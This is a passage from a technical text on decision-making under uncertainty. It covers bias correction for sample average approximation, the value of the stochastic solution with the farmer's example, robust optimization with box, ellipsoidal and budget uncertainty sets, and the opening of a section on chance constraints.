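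When data are limited, splitting them into separate batches loosens the bound. In the guessing example, 300 observations in 30 batches of ten give an average lower bound of 90, while one SAA problem with all 300 has an expected optimal value of 99.7. But the single problem gives no direct measure of its sampling error. Lam and Qian instead use bagging, in which they draw many overlapping subsamples from the same data, solve each one and average the optimal values. The subsamples can be larger than separate batches, which makes the bound tighter.

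Ordinary bootstrap intervals for such an average take a lot of computation, because every resample of the data requires solving all the subsample problems again. RoyChowdhury and Lam show that a handful of resamples, or even one, is enough for a valid interval in large samples, though fewer resamples make the interval wider. In their test with five tied options, 95% intervals had close to the intended coverage once the data set was large. These intervals are for the average optimal value at the chosen subsample size, so they still include its optimistic bias.

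When the optimal solution is probably unique and stable across samples, *Statistical Inference for Scenario-Based Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends the normal interval, which can be computed from a single SAA problem. Otherwise it recommends an interval from subsamples, which requires solving more problems.

### Correcting the estimate

Several methods correct the SAA value without new data. The jackknife estimates v*, which is 100 in the guessing example, while the others estimate the true cost of the SAA solution, which is 110. Their average results for ten observations are as follows.

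| Method | Average result | Extra problems to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected SAA value | 90 | 0 |
| Jackknife | 100 | 10 |
| Optimizer's Information Criterion | 108 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 111.1 | 10 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 112.5 | 5 |
| Five observations to decide, five to test | 120 | 0 |

The jackknife solves the problem again with each observation left out and uses the change in the optimal value to estimate the bias. Here the smaller problems average 88.9, so the corrected estimate is 10 × 90 − 9 × 88.9 = 100. This formula assumes that the bias is proportional to 1/n. If two options tie and the bias is proportional to 1/√n, the formula removes only about half of the bias. Partani (2007), in *Adaptive Jackknife Estimators for Stochastic Programming*, points out that planners usually do not know the rate at which the bias shrinks, and develops a jackknife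 that estimates this rate from the data.

Cross-validation optimizes on part of the data and tests the resulting decision on the rest, in rotation. Its cost estimate is too pessimistic because each decision uses fewer observations than the final one. Splitting the ten observations in half gives an unbiased estimate for a decision based on five of them, but that decision costs 120 on average, compared with 110 for one based on all ten.

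*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for the correction by showing that, in smooth problems without constraints, the average disappointment is approximately Tr(I⁻¹J)/n. With a single decision variable, I is the second derivative of the expected cost at the optimum, and J is the average squared first derivative of the cost there. In the guessing example, I = 2 and J = 4 × 100 = 400, so the formula gives 200/10 = 20, exactly the disappointment found earlier. In practice, the planner must estimate I and J from the same ten observations. The estimated correction is then 18 on average, which gives the 108 in the table.

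The formula measures how strongly each observation influences both the solution and its estimated cost. More decision variables usually increase the disappointment, while constraints reduce it because they limit how closely the solution can fit the sample. Iyengar and colleagues tested the criterion on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The sample average underestimated the true cost, five-fold cross-validation overestimated it, and the criterion came close to it. For linear objectives, the matrix I is not invertible, so the planner has to smooth the problem before applying the criterion.

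According to *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021), when a problem has many uncertain parameters and few observations of each, leaving out even a little data can make the decision much worse, so neither a held-out sample nor cross-validation is reliable. The paper instead corrects the optimistic bias in the in-sample performance of a policy that uses all the data.

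Recent work confirms that no correction is best for every purpose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) notes that sample splitting avoids the bias but uses up data. Analytical corrections keep the full sample, but the analyst has to tailor them to the optimization method. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares the bias, mean squared error and regret of corrections for choosing the best intervention in a randomized experiment, because removing the bias can make an estimate noisier.

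Splitting the data for only part of the analysis may not help. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies policies that choose which k people or units to treat to maximize an outcome. A common estimate of a policy's value adds to a model's predictions a correction for the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. Analysts often fit the model on separate data to avoid bias. If they chose the policy on the evaluation data, however, the selected units still tend to have outcomes that were high by chance, and the correction adds this luck to the estimate. To avoid this, analysts must also learn the policy on separate data, but they then evaluate the learning procedure rather than the policy they already chose.

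## The value of the stochastic solution

A planner who knows the exact distribution of the uncertain numbers can still choose to replace each one by its average and solve the resulting nominal problem, known as the mean-value problem. This common shortcut is much easier than solving a stochastic program, but the plan may cost more than calculated, and more than another plan would have. The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) is the expected gain from planning for the whole distribution instead of its mean.

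### Two-stage programs with recourse

In a two-stage stochastic program, the planner chooses the first-stage decisions x before the random quantities ξ are known, and the recourse decisions y afterwards. In the notation of Birge and Louveaux (2011), in *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*, the problem is

minimize cᵀx + E Q(x, ξ) subject to Ax = b, x ≥ 0

where Q(x, ξ) = min { qᵀy : Wy = h − Tx, y ≥ 0 }.

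The random vector ξ collects the uncertain entries of q, h and T. Q is the lowest cost of completing or repairing the plan once ξ is known. In a typical application, h contains the demands, Tx is what the first-stage decisions contribute to meeting them, and Wy is what the recourse adds. W is the same in every scenario, a condition called fixed recourse.

The planner must choose one x for all scenarios but can choose a different y for each. With a finite number of scenarios, the problem is a single large linear program with a separate copy of y for each scenario, and its objective weights each scenario by its probability.

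### The farmer's problem

Birge and Louveaux's standard example is a farmer who wants to maximize expected profit from 500 acres. The farmer needs 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn as cattle feed, and can buy any shortfall and sell any surplus. Sugar beets sell for 36 dollars a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons, and for 10 dollars a ton beyond it.

| | Wheat | Corn | Sugar beets |
|---|---|---|---|
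| Average yield (tons per acre) | 2.5 | 3 | 20 |
| Planting cost (dollars per acre) | 150 | 230 | 260 |
| Selling price (dollars per ton) | 170 | 150 | 36, then 10 |
| Purchase price (dollars per ton) | 238 | 210 | – |

Depending on the weather, all yields are 20% above average, average, or 20% below average, with equal probability. The acreages are first-stage decisions, and the sales and purchases after the harvest are recourse decisions. The next table gives each plan's profit in dollars, based on the scenario results in *The Farmers Problem* (Vatn, 2024).

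| Plan (acres of wheat, corn, beets) | Good year | Average year | Bad year | Mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-value plan (120, 80, 300) | 148,000 | 118,600 | 55,120 | 107,240 |
| Stochastic plan (170, 80, 250) | 167,000 | 109,350 | 48,820 | 108,390 |
| Best plan for each year, with perfect foresight | 167,667 | 118,600 | 59,950 | 115,406 |

The mean-value plan has a forecast profit of 118,600 dollars but earns 107,240 on average. Profit exceeds the forecast by 29,400 dollars in a good year and falls short by 63,480 in a bad one. Most of this asymmetry comes from the beets. The plan fills the quota exactly in an average year, so the 1,200 extra tons in a good year sell for only 10 dollars each, while the 1,200 missing tons in a bad year cost the farmer 36 dollars each.

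The stochastic plan moves 50 acres from beets to wheat, so that the beets just fill the quota in a good year. On these 50 acres, beets would bring in 240 dollars an acre in a good year, 720 in an average year and 576 in a bad year. After planting costs, their average profit would be 252 dollars an acre. Wheat earns an average of 275 dollars an acre, which is 23 dollars more. Over 50 acres the gain is 1,150 dollars, which equals the difference between the two plans' mean profits.

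The stochastic plan earns less than the mean-value plan in average and bad years and makes up for this only in good years, so it is not the safer plan. The farmer in this model cares only about average profit, but a farmer who feared a bad year most might prefer the mean-value plan.

### Four values and their order

Returning to costs, let z(x, ξ) = cᵀx + Q(x, ξ) be the total cost of plan x in scenario ξ, let ξ̄ be the mean of ξ, and let x̄ be the mean-value solution. Four values describe what the planner can expect:

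| Value | Definition | Farmer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-and-see value, WS | E [min over x of z(x, ξ)] | 115,406 |
| Stochastic optimum, RP (for "recourse problem") | min over x of E z(x, ξ) | 108,390 |
| Promise of the mean-value problem, EV | min over x of z(x, ξ̄) | 118,600 |
| Expected result of the mean-value solution, EEV | E z(x̄, ξ) | 107,240 |

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is RP − WS, the most a planner should pay to learn ξ before choosing x. The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) is EEV − RP. For profits, the order of subtraction is reversed, which gives the farmer an EVPI of $7,016 and a VSS of $1,150.

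Neither can be negative, because WS ≤ RP ≤ EEV. In every scenario, the best plan for that scenario costs no more than the stochastic plan, and taking averages gives the first inequality. The second holds because x̄ is one of the plans the stochastic program could have chosen.

If the costs q are also fixed, then EV ≤ RP. Averaging the stochastic plan's recourse actions over all scenarios gives a plan that is feasible in the mean-value problem, because the constraints are linear, and that costs exactly RP there. Since RP is the lowest attainable average cost, the mean-value solution's average cost is never below EV, the cost predicted for it.

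Albert Madansky's *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* (1960) studied these relations for problems in which only h is random. In that case EV ≤ WS also holds, because the planner can average the first-stage plans as well as the recourse. Birge and Louveaux also state this inequality for random T, but it can fail in that case. Suppose a field costs 100 dollars to plant, and its yield is equally likely to be worth nothing or 300 dollars. In the mean-value problem, the yield is worth 150 dollars, so planting earns 50 dollars. A farmer who knew the yield in advance would plant only in good years and earn 100 dollars on average. The averaging argument fails here because the farmer plants more when the yield is higher.

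The average disappointment, EEV − EV, is an upper bound on VSS that the planner can calculate without solving the stochastic program. For the farmer it is 11,360 dollars, about ten times the actual VSS. In *The value of the stochastic solution* (1982), Birge derived tighter bounds from smaller programs, at a time when most planners found stochastic programs too difficult to use. In one version, each smaller program combines a reference scenario with one other scenario.

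VSS is the regret of the mean-value solution. The farmer's disappointment therefore consists of 1,150 dollars of regret and 10,210 dollars by which the predicted profit exceeded the best attainable average. The second part is 90% of the total, and no plan could have avoided it. Perfect weather forecasts would have recovered 7,016 dollars of it, but not the other 3,194. The stochastic program removes the whole disappointment, since it predicts a profit of 108,390 dollars and achieves that on average, but it does so mainly by lowering the prediction.

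If only the costs or prices in q are random, the forecast errs in the other direction. The planner can adapt the recourse to the prices, so variation around the mean can only help, and the mean-value solution does at least as well on average as forecast. Delage, Arroyo and Ye (2013) show in *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs* that in this case the mean-value solution has the best guaranteed expected profit if the planner knows the mean but little else about the distribution. In three airline fleet problems, they calculated that a full stochastic model could add at most 6%, 1% and 7% to expected profit.

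### When the mean is good enough

VSS and EVPI are both zero if the same first-stage decision is best in every scenario and for the mean. Cavellucci and Usberti (2026), in *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty*, found nearly this case when they chose which switches to open and close in 12 electricity networks to reduce power losses. VSS was zero in seven networks and at most 0.04% in the others. Their three scenarios multiplied every load by 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3, which changes the losses of all layouts by nearly the same factor and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The mean-value forecast still understates expected losses, by about 4% by their approximation, because losses grow with the square of the load. Uncertainty about where in the network demand will occur would be more likely to change the best layout.

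VSS can be zero while EVPI is large. Suppose a drum of gloss in the paint workshop earns 10 or 50 dollars with equal probability, and the workshop must fix its production beforehand. The nominal plan, which assumes the average of 30 dollars, is the best fixed plan, so VSS is zero. This plan earns 1,800 dollars on average. If the workshop knew the profit per drum in advance, it would earn 1,600 or 2,500 dollars, which averages 2,050, so EVPI is 250 dollars.

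VSS can be positive even when EVPI is zero, if the mean-value problem has several optimal solutions. In one of Birge and Louveaux's examples, the planner divides one unit between two activities, and ξ is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3. Giving one-third to the first activity is optimal for every value of ξ, so EVPI is zero. For the mean value of 2, however, any share from zero to two-thirds is optimal. A solver may return zero, which has an average cost of 6.75 instead of 4, so VSS is 2.75.

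Applied studies report similar results. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Framework for Environmentally Sensitive Oil Spill Response* (2025) models where to place equipment in the Arctic. Its stochastic plan scores 35% higher than the mean-value plan, and EVPI is zero. *Securing the Flow* (2026) models energy imports by sea when straits such as Hormuz may close. VSS is 1.35% of the total cost, and EVPI is 0.027%. The stochastic plan opens 18 transport links, compared with 13 in the mean-value plan. The planner can use the extra links to reroute cargo after a disruption, and knowing about the disruption in advance adds little.

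More variation does not necessarily make either measure larger. In another of Birge and Louveaux's examples, a buyer orders x tons at 6 dollars a ton and pays 10 dollars for every ton by which the order differs from demand. Demand averages 0.5 tons in all four cases below.

| Possible demands (probability) | Variance | EVPI | VSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (50%), 2/3 (50%) | 0.028 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 (75%), 0.8 (25%) | 0.030 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
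| 0 (20%), 0.625 (80%) | 0.063 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0 (50%), 1 (50%) | 0.250 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

In the third case, every order between 0 and 0.625 tons has the same expected cost, so ordering the average demand is as good as any other choice. Birge and Louveaux conclude that there is probably no general rule for predicting the two measures. Problem size may matter in some applications. In *Charging station location planning for electric trucks under demand and grid uncertainty* (2026), for example, VSS is below 1% for the smallest networks and rises with the number of routes.

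### What can be kept from the mean-value solution

A large VSS shows that the mean-value solution is poor, but not why. Maggioni and Wallace (2012), in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, ask whether it selects the wrong activities or only the wrong quantities. Their skeleton test excludes every first-stage activity that the mean-value solution leaves at zero and optimizes the remaining quantities for the whole distribution. Their upgrading test lets the stochastic program raise the mean-value quantities but not lower them. The loss in each test is the amount by which the result falls short of the stochastic optimum, and it lies between zero and VSS.

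| Problem (euros) | Mean-value promise | Mean-value result | Stochastic optimum | VSS | Skeleton loss | Upgrading loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking trucks (cost) | 294,898 | 495,788 | 438,304 | 57,484 | 23,910 | 0 |
| Making furniture (profit) | 4,165 | 865 | 1,142 | 277 | 0 | 277 |
| Running generators (cost) | 104,000 | 127,878 | 115,478 | 12,400 | 12,400 | 0 |

In the truck problem, a Sicilian cement producer books vehicles before it knows demand or its four suppliers' output. The mean-value solution books 736 vehicles from the two cheapest suppliers, while the stochastic solution books 1,080 from three. The mean-value solution omits a useful supplier, but all its bookings are safe to use as minimums. In the furniture maker's problem, both solutions include desks and tables but no chairs, so the mean-value solution selects the right products. But it makes too many of them,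 and its quantities are useless as minimums.

The mean-value plan shuts down four generators that average demand doesn't require, and the operator has to restart some of them at a high cost if demand rises. The stochastic solution keeps three of the four running. The mean-value plan again correctly identifies the minimum set of generators to keep on. *Stochastic Fleet Size and Mix Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem* (2025) likewise finds that delivery companies can start with the mean-value fleet and add to it at little extra cost.

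The avoidable share of the disappointment also differs between these problems. VSS makes up 8% of the disappointment for the furniture maker, 29% for the cement producer and 52% for the generators, compared with 10% for the farmer.

Both tests still require solving a stochastic program, though the one in the skeleton test is smaller. Maggioni and Wallace suggest testing small instances to learn what to trust in instances too large to solve. They call this a heuristic because changing a single number in a problem can change its VSS drastically.

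### When the distribution is wrong

VSS measures the cost of ignoring variation under a distribution the planner assumes is correct, not the cost of errors in that distribution. Suppose the farmer still assumes three equally likely scenarios, but good years really occur 20% of the time, and average and bad years 40% each. The stochastic plan then earns 96,668 dollars on average, 11,722 less than predicted. This shortfall is slightly larger than the original disappointment of the mean-value plan, which would now earn 2,420 dollars more than the stochastic plan. The farmer would still calculate a VSS of 1,150 dollars in favour of the stochastic plan. If average and bad years remain equally likely, the stochastic plan loses its advantage once the probability of a good year falls below about 29%.

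The VSS can never reveal such a reversal, because the stochastic plan is by definition the best plan for the assumed scenarios. The course notes *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* therefore recommend also evaluating both measures on a different set of scenarios. This also guards against optimistic bias when the scenarios are a sample.

*The Value of the Right Distribution in Stochastic Programming* (Maggioni, Cagnolari and Bertazzi) measures the expected loss from optimizing for a guessed distribution when a different one is true. This measure generalizes VSS, since the mean-value problem uses the guess that the random quantity always equals its mean. In the paper's example, a retailer knows only the range of demand and orders stock for an exponential distribution cut off at the top of that range. If demand is really uniform over the range, the retailer's expected cost is at most 28%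 above the minimum, whatever the purchase, storage and shortage costs. To calculate such a loss, the planner must specify the possible true distributions, which is also the starting point of distributionally robust optimization.

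## Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts

A stochastic program needs a probability distribution, and planners often don't have a reliable one. The coefficients of PILOT4 are fixed numbers that somebody once measured. As Ben-Tal and colleagues point out, it hardly makes sense to ask how the true values are distributed around the printed ones, but an engineer may well know that they lie within 0.1% of them. Robust optimization needs only this kind of knowledge. The planner chooses an uncertainty set U of possible data and solves the robust counterpart:

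minimize t subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U

Here t is a guaranteed upper bound on the cost of the plan x for all data in U. The definition assumes that the planner must fix x before learning the true data and is not responsible for what happens if the data fall outside U.

### From infinitely many constraints to a few

A range contains infinitely many values, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints. To make them finite, take one row, aᵀx ≤ b, and suppose that each coefficient aⱼ differs from its estimate āⱼ by at most dⱼ. Write aⱼ = āⱼ + dⱼζⱼ, so that ζⱼ measures the error as a fraction of its largest size, and let Z be the set of error vectors ζ that the planner wants to guard against. The row holds for all of them exactly when it holds for the worst one:

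āᵀx + max over ζ in Z of Σ dⱼxⱼζⱼ ≤ b

The maximum is the protection term, the slack that the plan must leave. It is still an optimization problem inside a constraint, and linear programming duality removes it. Every linear maximization problem has a dual, which is a minimization problem. Each feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the maximum, and the lowest of these bounds equals it. If Z is a bounded set described by linear inequalities Gζ ≤ g, and vⱼ = dⱼxⱼ, then

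max { vᵀζ : Gζ ≤ g } = min { gᵀy : Gᵀy = v, y ≥ 0 }

The plan is therefore safe exactly when some y satisfies

āᵀx + gᵀy ≤ b, Gᵀy = v, y ≥ 0

The constraint no longer needs the "min" because one such y is enough to prove that the worst case fits within b. The planner adds y to the decision variables and again has an ordinary linear program, though a somewhat larger one. For an ellipsoidal set, the same steps lead to a conic quadratic program, which contains square roots of sums of squares but can also be solved efficiently, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*.

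This method treats each row separately, which sometimes makes the plan more cautious than seems necessary. Suppose two shops together sell at most 100 drums, but all the demand may fall on either one. A fixed plan that always meets demand must stock 100 drums in each shop, as if both could sell 100 at once. If the planner could ship the drums after seeing the demand, 100 in total would be enough. The adjustable robust counterpart allows such recourse by letting some decisions depend on the revealed data. It is usually too hard to solve, so planners often restrict these decisions to linear functions of the data.

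Equality constraints need care for the same reason. With exact data, "resin used plus resin left over equals 100" is equivalent to "resin used is at most 100". In a robust counterpart, the planner would have to fix the leftover amount before knowing how much resin the paint needs, so no plan that uses an uncertain amount of resin could satisfy the equality.

### Three protection terms for one row

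Suppose the paint workshop now makes four products. The last column gives uⱼ = dⱼ|xⱼ|, the most that an error in one coefficient can add to the resin needed.

| Product | Drums | Resin per drum (kg) | Largest error (kg) | Largest extra need uⱼ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Matt | 40 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Primer | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Varnish | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

By the estimates, the plan needs 110 kilograms of resin. How much more the workshop should have in stock depends on the set.

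Soyster's box lets every error reach its limit at once. The protection term is the sum of all the uⱼ, here 9 kilograms.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and independently El Ghaoui and his co-authors, used ellipsoids. The simplest ellipsoid, with each error ζⱼ measured in units of its largest value, is a ball, Σζⱼ² ≤ Ω², whose radius Ω the planner chooses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σuⱼζⱼ is at most Ω√(Σuⱼ²), and it reaches this value when the errors are proportional to the uⱼ. With Ω = 1 the term is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5 kilograms. In the worst case, the error is 80% of its largest value for gloss, 40% for matt and primer, and 20% for varnish.

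Bertsimas and Sim (2004) keep each error within its range but limit the sum of their sizes, Σ|ζⱼ|, to a budget Γ. If Γ is a whole number, the worst case spends the budget on the Γ largest uⱼ. With Γ = 2 the term is 4 + 2 = 6 kilograms, and with Γ = 2.5 it is 7, because half of the next error is added. To write this as linear constraints, take any λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0 with λ + pⱼ ≥ uⱼ for every j. For errors of sizes zⱼ within the budget,

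Σuⱼzⱼ ≤ Σ(λ + pⱼ)zⱼ ≤ Γλ + Σpⱼ

With λ = 2, p = 2 for gloss and p = 0 for the others, the right-hand side is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, which equals the worst case. The dual variable λ is the rate at which the worst case grows with the budget Γ, here 2 kilograms of resin per unit for a small increase.

| Set | Protection term | Value (kg) | Resin required (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Σuⱼ | 9 | 119 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | Ω√(Σuⱼ²) | 5 | 115 |
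| Budget, Γ = 2 | sum of the Γ largest uⱼ | 6 | 116 |

With Ω = 2, the ball would require 10 kilograms, more than the errors can add. Planners avoid this by using only the part of the ball inside the box. The budget set has the practical advantage that its counterpart stays a linear program.

### How often a protected row fails

The box prevents any violation if the ranges are right. The smaller sets leave some errors uncovered, but the probability that these cause a violation is bounded. Suppose the errors ζⱼ are independent, have mean zero and never exceed 1 in absolute value, and the plan is fixed before they are drawn. Then a row with the ellipsoidal protection term is violated with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2).

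The proof is short. For any s, the curve e^(sζ) lies below the straight line between its end points at ζ = −1 and ζ = 1. Since ζ averages zero, the average of e^(sζ) is at most (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, which is at most exp(s²/2). The errors are independent, so these averages multiply, and the average of exp(sΣuⱼζⱼ) is at most exp(s²Σuⱼ²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that Σuⱼζⱼ exceeds Ω√(Σuⱼ²) is then at most

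exp(s²Σuⱼ²/2 − sΩ√(Σuⱼ²))

Choosing s = Ω/√(Σuⱼ²) makes this equal to exp(−Ω²/2). An Ω of 3.04 keeps the probability below 1%, and an Ω of 5.26 keeps it below one in a million, regardless of how many coefficients the row has.

For a row with n uncertain coefficients, the budget set bounds the probability of violation by exp(−Γ²/2n). The absolute values of n errors sum to at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares, so a budget of Γ = Ω√n covers every point of the ball of radius Ω that lies inside the box. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that the part of the ball inside the box has the same bound as the whole ball, so the budget set, which contains that part, has it too. Bertsimas and Sim assumed symmetric errors, but a mean of zero is enough for this bound.

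Bertsimas and Sim also give a tighter bound that does use symmetry, roughly 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 200 uncertain coefficients, Γ = 33.9 keeps the probability of a violation below 1%. The simpler bound guarantees only that this probability is at most 5.7%, and it needs a Γ of about 43 to reach 1%. The tighter bound is nearly exact if all the uⱼ are equal and each error is equally likely to be at its upper or lower limit, since the row then fails in almost 1% of cases. If the errors are instead spread evenly over their ranges, it fails in less than 0.002% of cases.

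An uncertainty set can protect a plan even if it is unlikely to contain the actual errors. In that example with errors at their limits, the error sizes always add up to 200, so the budget set of 33.9 contains no error vector that can occur. The set still protects the plan because the row fails only if enough errors push it in the same direction, and hundreds of independent errors rarely do.

In the four-product row, both Ω = 1 and Γ = 2 give a bound of 61%. If each error is at one of its limits with equal probability, the workshop runs short in 2 of the 16 combinations, or 12.5% of the time, compared with half the time without protection. The bounds are too loose to be much use for rows this short.

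The requirement that the plan be fixed before the errors are drawn matters when the estimates already contain the errors. Suppose 50 equally good plans have independent estimates of their resin needs, and each estimate plus its margin has a 1% chance of being too low. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is the one with the largest underestimate. If the margins are equal, this plan runs short whenever any of the 50 would, which happens about 40% of the time. The box's guarantee holds however the planner chose the plan, because it covers every error in the range.

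### When errors move together

Correlation between errors can invalidate the probability bounds. In the example with 200 equal terms, if each error is at one of its limits and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 200 + 39,800ρ. If the total is still roughly normal for small ρ, the chance of exceeding a budget of 33.9 is as follows.

| Correlation between any two errors | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of a violation |
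|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 24.5 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 46.8 | 24% |
| 1 | 200 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect in most data, but it makes violations about nine times as frequent. One faulty scale in the workshop could produce a much larger correlation.

The remedy is to apply the set to the independent causes of the errors rather than to the coefficients. Suppose gloss and primer contain the same pigment, so their errors always go in the same direction. Their terms then add up to 6 kilograms before squaring, and the ellipsoidal protection with Ω = 1 rises from 5 to √(36 + 4 + 1) = 6.4 kilograms. If their errors always went in opposite directions, the protection would fall to √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 kilograms. If all four errors moved together, it would be 9 kilograms, the same as for the box. More generally, if V is the covariance matrix of the coefficients, the protection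 term is Ω√(xᵀVx), and the bound exp(−Ω²/2) still holds for normally distributed errors.

### The circular antenna

The antenna study in the 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues shows what these terms do in an engineering problem. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and its total signal in each direction is a weighted sum of the rings' signals. The designer chooses the weights to keep the total signal between 0.9 and 1 at angles of 77 to 90 degrees above the plane of the rings and to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the signal's largest absolute value between 0 and 70 degrees. On a finite grid of angles, this is a linear program.

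The nominal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018. No device reproduces the computed weights exactly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied each weight by an independent random factor and recorded the lowest and highest sidelobe level in 100 trials. They did the same for two robust designs, both computed to withstand errors of 0.1%.

| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% | Largest miss of the 0.9–1 band, errors up to 2% |
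|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 | 23,756 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 | 0.009 |
| Box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 | 0 |

With errors of only 0.1%, the nominal design produces sidelobes at least a hundred times as strong as the intended beam. Errors this small can produce a level of 536 only if the sizes of the 40 terms add up to more than 500,000 in some direction. The design must therefore rely on huge terms that nearly cancel, as the fragile constraint in PILOT4 does. The robust counterparts avoid such designs because their protection terms grow with the weights. This also explains why both robust designs barely change under errors 20 times as large as those they were planned for.

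The ellipsoidal design has a 41% lower sidelobe level than the box design. Unlike the box design, it uses the independence of the 40 errors. At 2% it misses the band slightly, while the box design stays within it.

### Choosing the set

In engineering, the set often comes from tolerances. A supplier guarantees the content of a material to within 2%, or a machine sets a weight to within 0.1%, and these limits define a box. Engineers who doubt their model can enlarge the set, just as they make the bars of a bridge 30 to 50% thicker than calculated. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that a single probability distribution cannot be enlarged this way. Probabilities must add up to one, so a planner who gives more probability to some dangerous cases must give less to others.

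*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) shows how to build the uncertainty set from a sample of past values, using a statistical hypothesis test. The planner first collects all distributions that the test would not reject at level α. This confidence region contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. For every direction in the space of errors, the planner then calculates, or bounds from above, the highest level that any of these distributions exceeds with probability ε. The uncertainty set is the one whose worst case in each direction equals this level or bound.

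The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the sample, every plan that is robust over the set satisfies the uncertain constraint with probability at least 1 − ε. Because it holds for all these plans at once, it also covers a plan that an optimizer chose using the same data, unlike the simple bounds above.

Some of the tests require independent errors, while others use only the mean and covariance. If the planner knew the mean and covariance exactly and nothing else, the protection term would be √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations, or 9.95 for an ε of 1%. For independent, bounded errors, 3.04 standard deviations are enough, where the standard deviation is calculated as if each error were always at one of its limits. The first multiplier is larger because it must also cover errors that are dependent or have no known bounds.

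All of the sets shrink as data accumulate, but their size also depends on how the threshold is calculated. In a two-dimensional example with 100 observations and standard deviations of about 1, a threshold from a general-purpose inequality allows the true mean to lie up to 3.8 away from the sample mean. A threshold that Bertsimas and colleagues calculate by resampling the data reduces this distance to 0.26, but it is only approximately valid.

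With several uncertain constraints, the planner can divide the permitted failure probability equally among them. If the optimizer instead searches for a better division, its choice depends on the sample, and for some sets the guarantee then fails with probability far above α. The guarantee remains valid if the confidence region does not depend on ε, because it then holds for all values of ε simultaneously.

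### If the truth lies outside the set

The robust counterpart guarantees feasibility only for data in the set, but for a linear row the violation grows gradually outside it. If an error vector is t times as large as one in the set, it adds at most t times the protection term, so the violation is at most t − 1 times that term. A workshop with 119 kilograms of resin has enough for every error in the box. If the errors are up to 50% larger than the stated limits, it runs short by at most 4.5 kilograms. A small protection term therefore also limits the violation when the set is badly chosen.

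Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, build this limit into the problem by requiring full protection inside the set and a controlled loss of performance outside it. In the version in the 2009 book by Ben-Tal and colleagues, the violation can be at most a chosen number α times the distance between the true data and the set. If only the coefficients of a row are uncertain and distance is Euclidean, moving them by δ can add up to δ√(Σxⱼ²) to the violation. The extra requirement is then √(Σxⱼ²) ≤ α, which caps the size of the plan.

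### Where the counterpart becomes intractable

For linear programs, the robust counterpart is efficiently solvable whenever the set is convex and has a manageable description, but this is not true of nonlinear constraints. The inner problem for a linear constraint maximizes a linear function of the errors, whereas in a convex quadratic constraint the errors can enter as squares, and the inner problem then maximizes a convex function. Over a box, such a function has its maximum at a corner, and a box with 40 uncertain numbers has about a trillion corners. Even checking whether a given plan is robust can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For semidefinite programs, whose constraints require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, the robust counterpart is NP-hard in general even with an ellipsoidal set.

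Some special cases remain solvable. A truss is a framework of bars, and its compliance measures how far it gives way under a load. In an example from the 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues, a truss designed for a single load has a compliance of 1.000 under that load, but a stray load 1% as large can make the compliance 17 times as high. When the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid of loads, the robust counterpart is a solvable semidefinite program. The resulting truss has a compliance of 1.002 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under any load in the set, which includes stray loads up to 10% as large as the intended one.

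In harder cases, planners use a safe approximation, a solvable problem that accepts only robust plans but may reject some robust plans too. For convex quadratic constraints with a box, one approximation is too strict by a factor of at most π/2 (about 1.57), meaning that any plan it rejects would fail if the errors were that much larger. Planners rarely know the size of their errors more precisely than this, so the extra strictness is often acceptable. For semidefinite programs with a ball of errors, the known factor can grow with the size of the problem.

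Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tried the quadratic approximation on the same 40 rings, this time minimizing the root-mean-square distance from an ideal signal. The nominal design has a distance of 0.014, but errors of up to 2% raise it to between 2.9 and 19.6. The approximately robust design has a distance of 0.025 with or without these errors.

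## Chance constraints

An uncertainty set limits the probability of a broken constraint only indirectly, and the resulting bounds can be loose. A planner who knows the distribution of the errors can set this probability directly. A chance constraint allows the plan x to break a condition with at most a chosen probability ε:

P(F(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

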